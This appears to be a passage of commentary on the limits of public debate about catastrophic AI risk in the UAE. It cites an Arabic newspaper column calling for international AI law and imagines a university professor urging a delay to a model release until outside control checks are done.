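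Catastrophic AI risk can be discussed in Arabic. Several columnists wrote about extinction in September 2026, and on 23 October Abdullah Belhaif Al Nuaimi, a former Emirati climate minister, asked in the headline of his column in Al Bayan why the world needs international legislation on AI now. He was writing for ordinary newspaper readers. However, a former minister has plenty of standing, and his demand for international law does not target Emirati programmes.

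Lungu and Xing are the exceptions to the idea that people may only add to what the state is doing. Lungu wanted a slower pace, and Xing attacked the reasoning behind a declaration the government had signed. Neither is known to have got into trouble. Lungu addressed her advice to the whole world, and Xing's argument favoured the AI industry the state is trying to build.

No MBZUAI professor is known to have tested how far this tolerance goes by writing that the university should not release its next K2 model until outsiders have checked whether people can control it. A professor who did so would have the same institutional protection as Xing and could write in English for the same expert readers. If the university let her publish and replied with evidence, that would show that a secure post is enough to start a domestic debate. If it didn't, it would seem more likely that Xing is free to contradict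 the government only when his views are optimistic.
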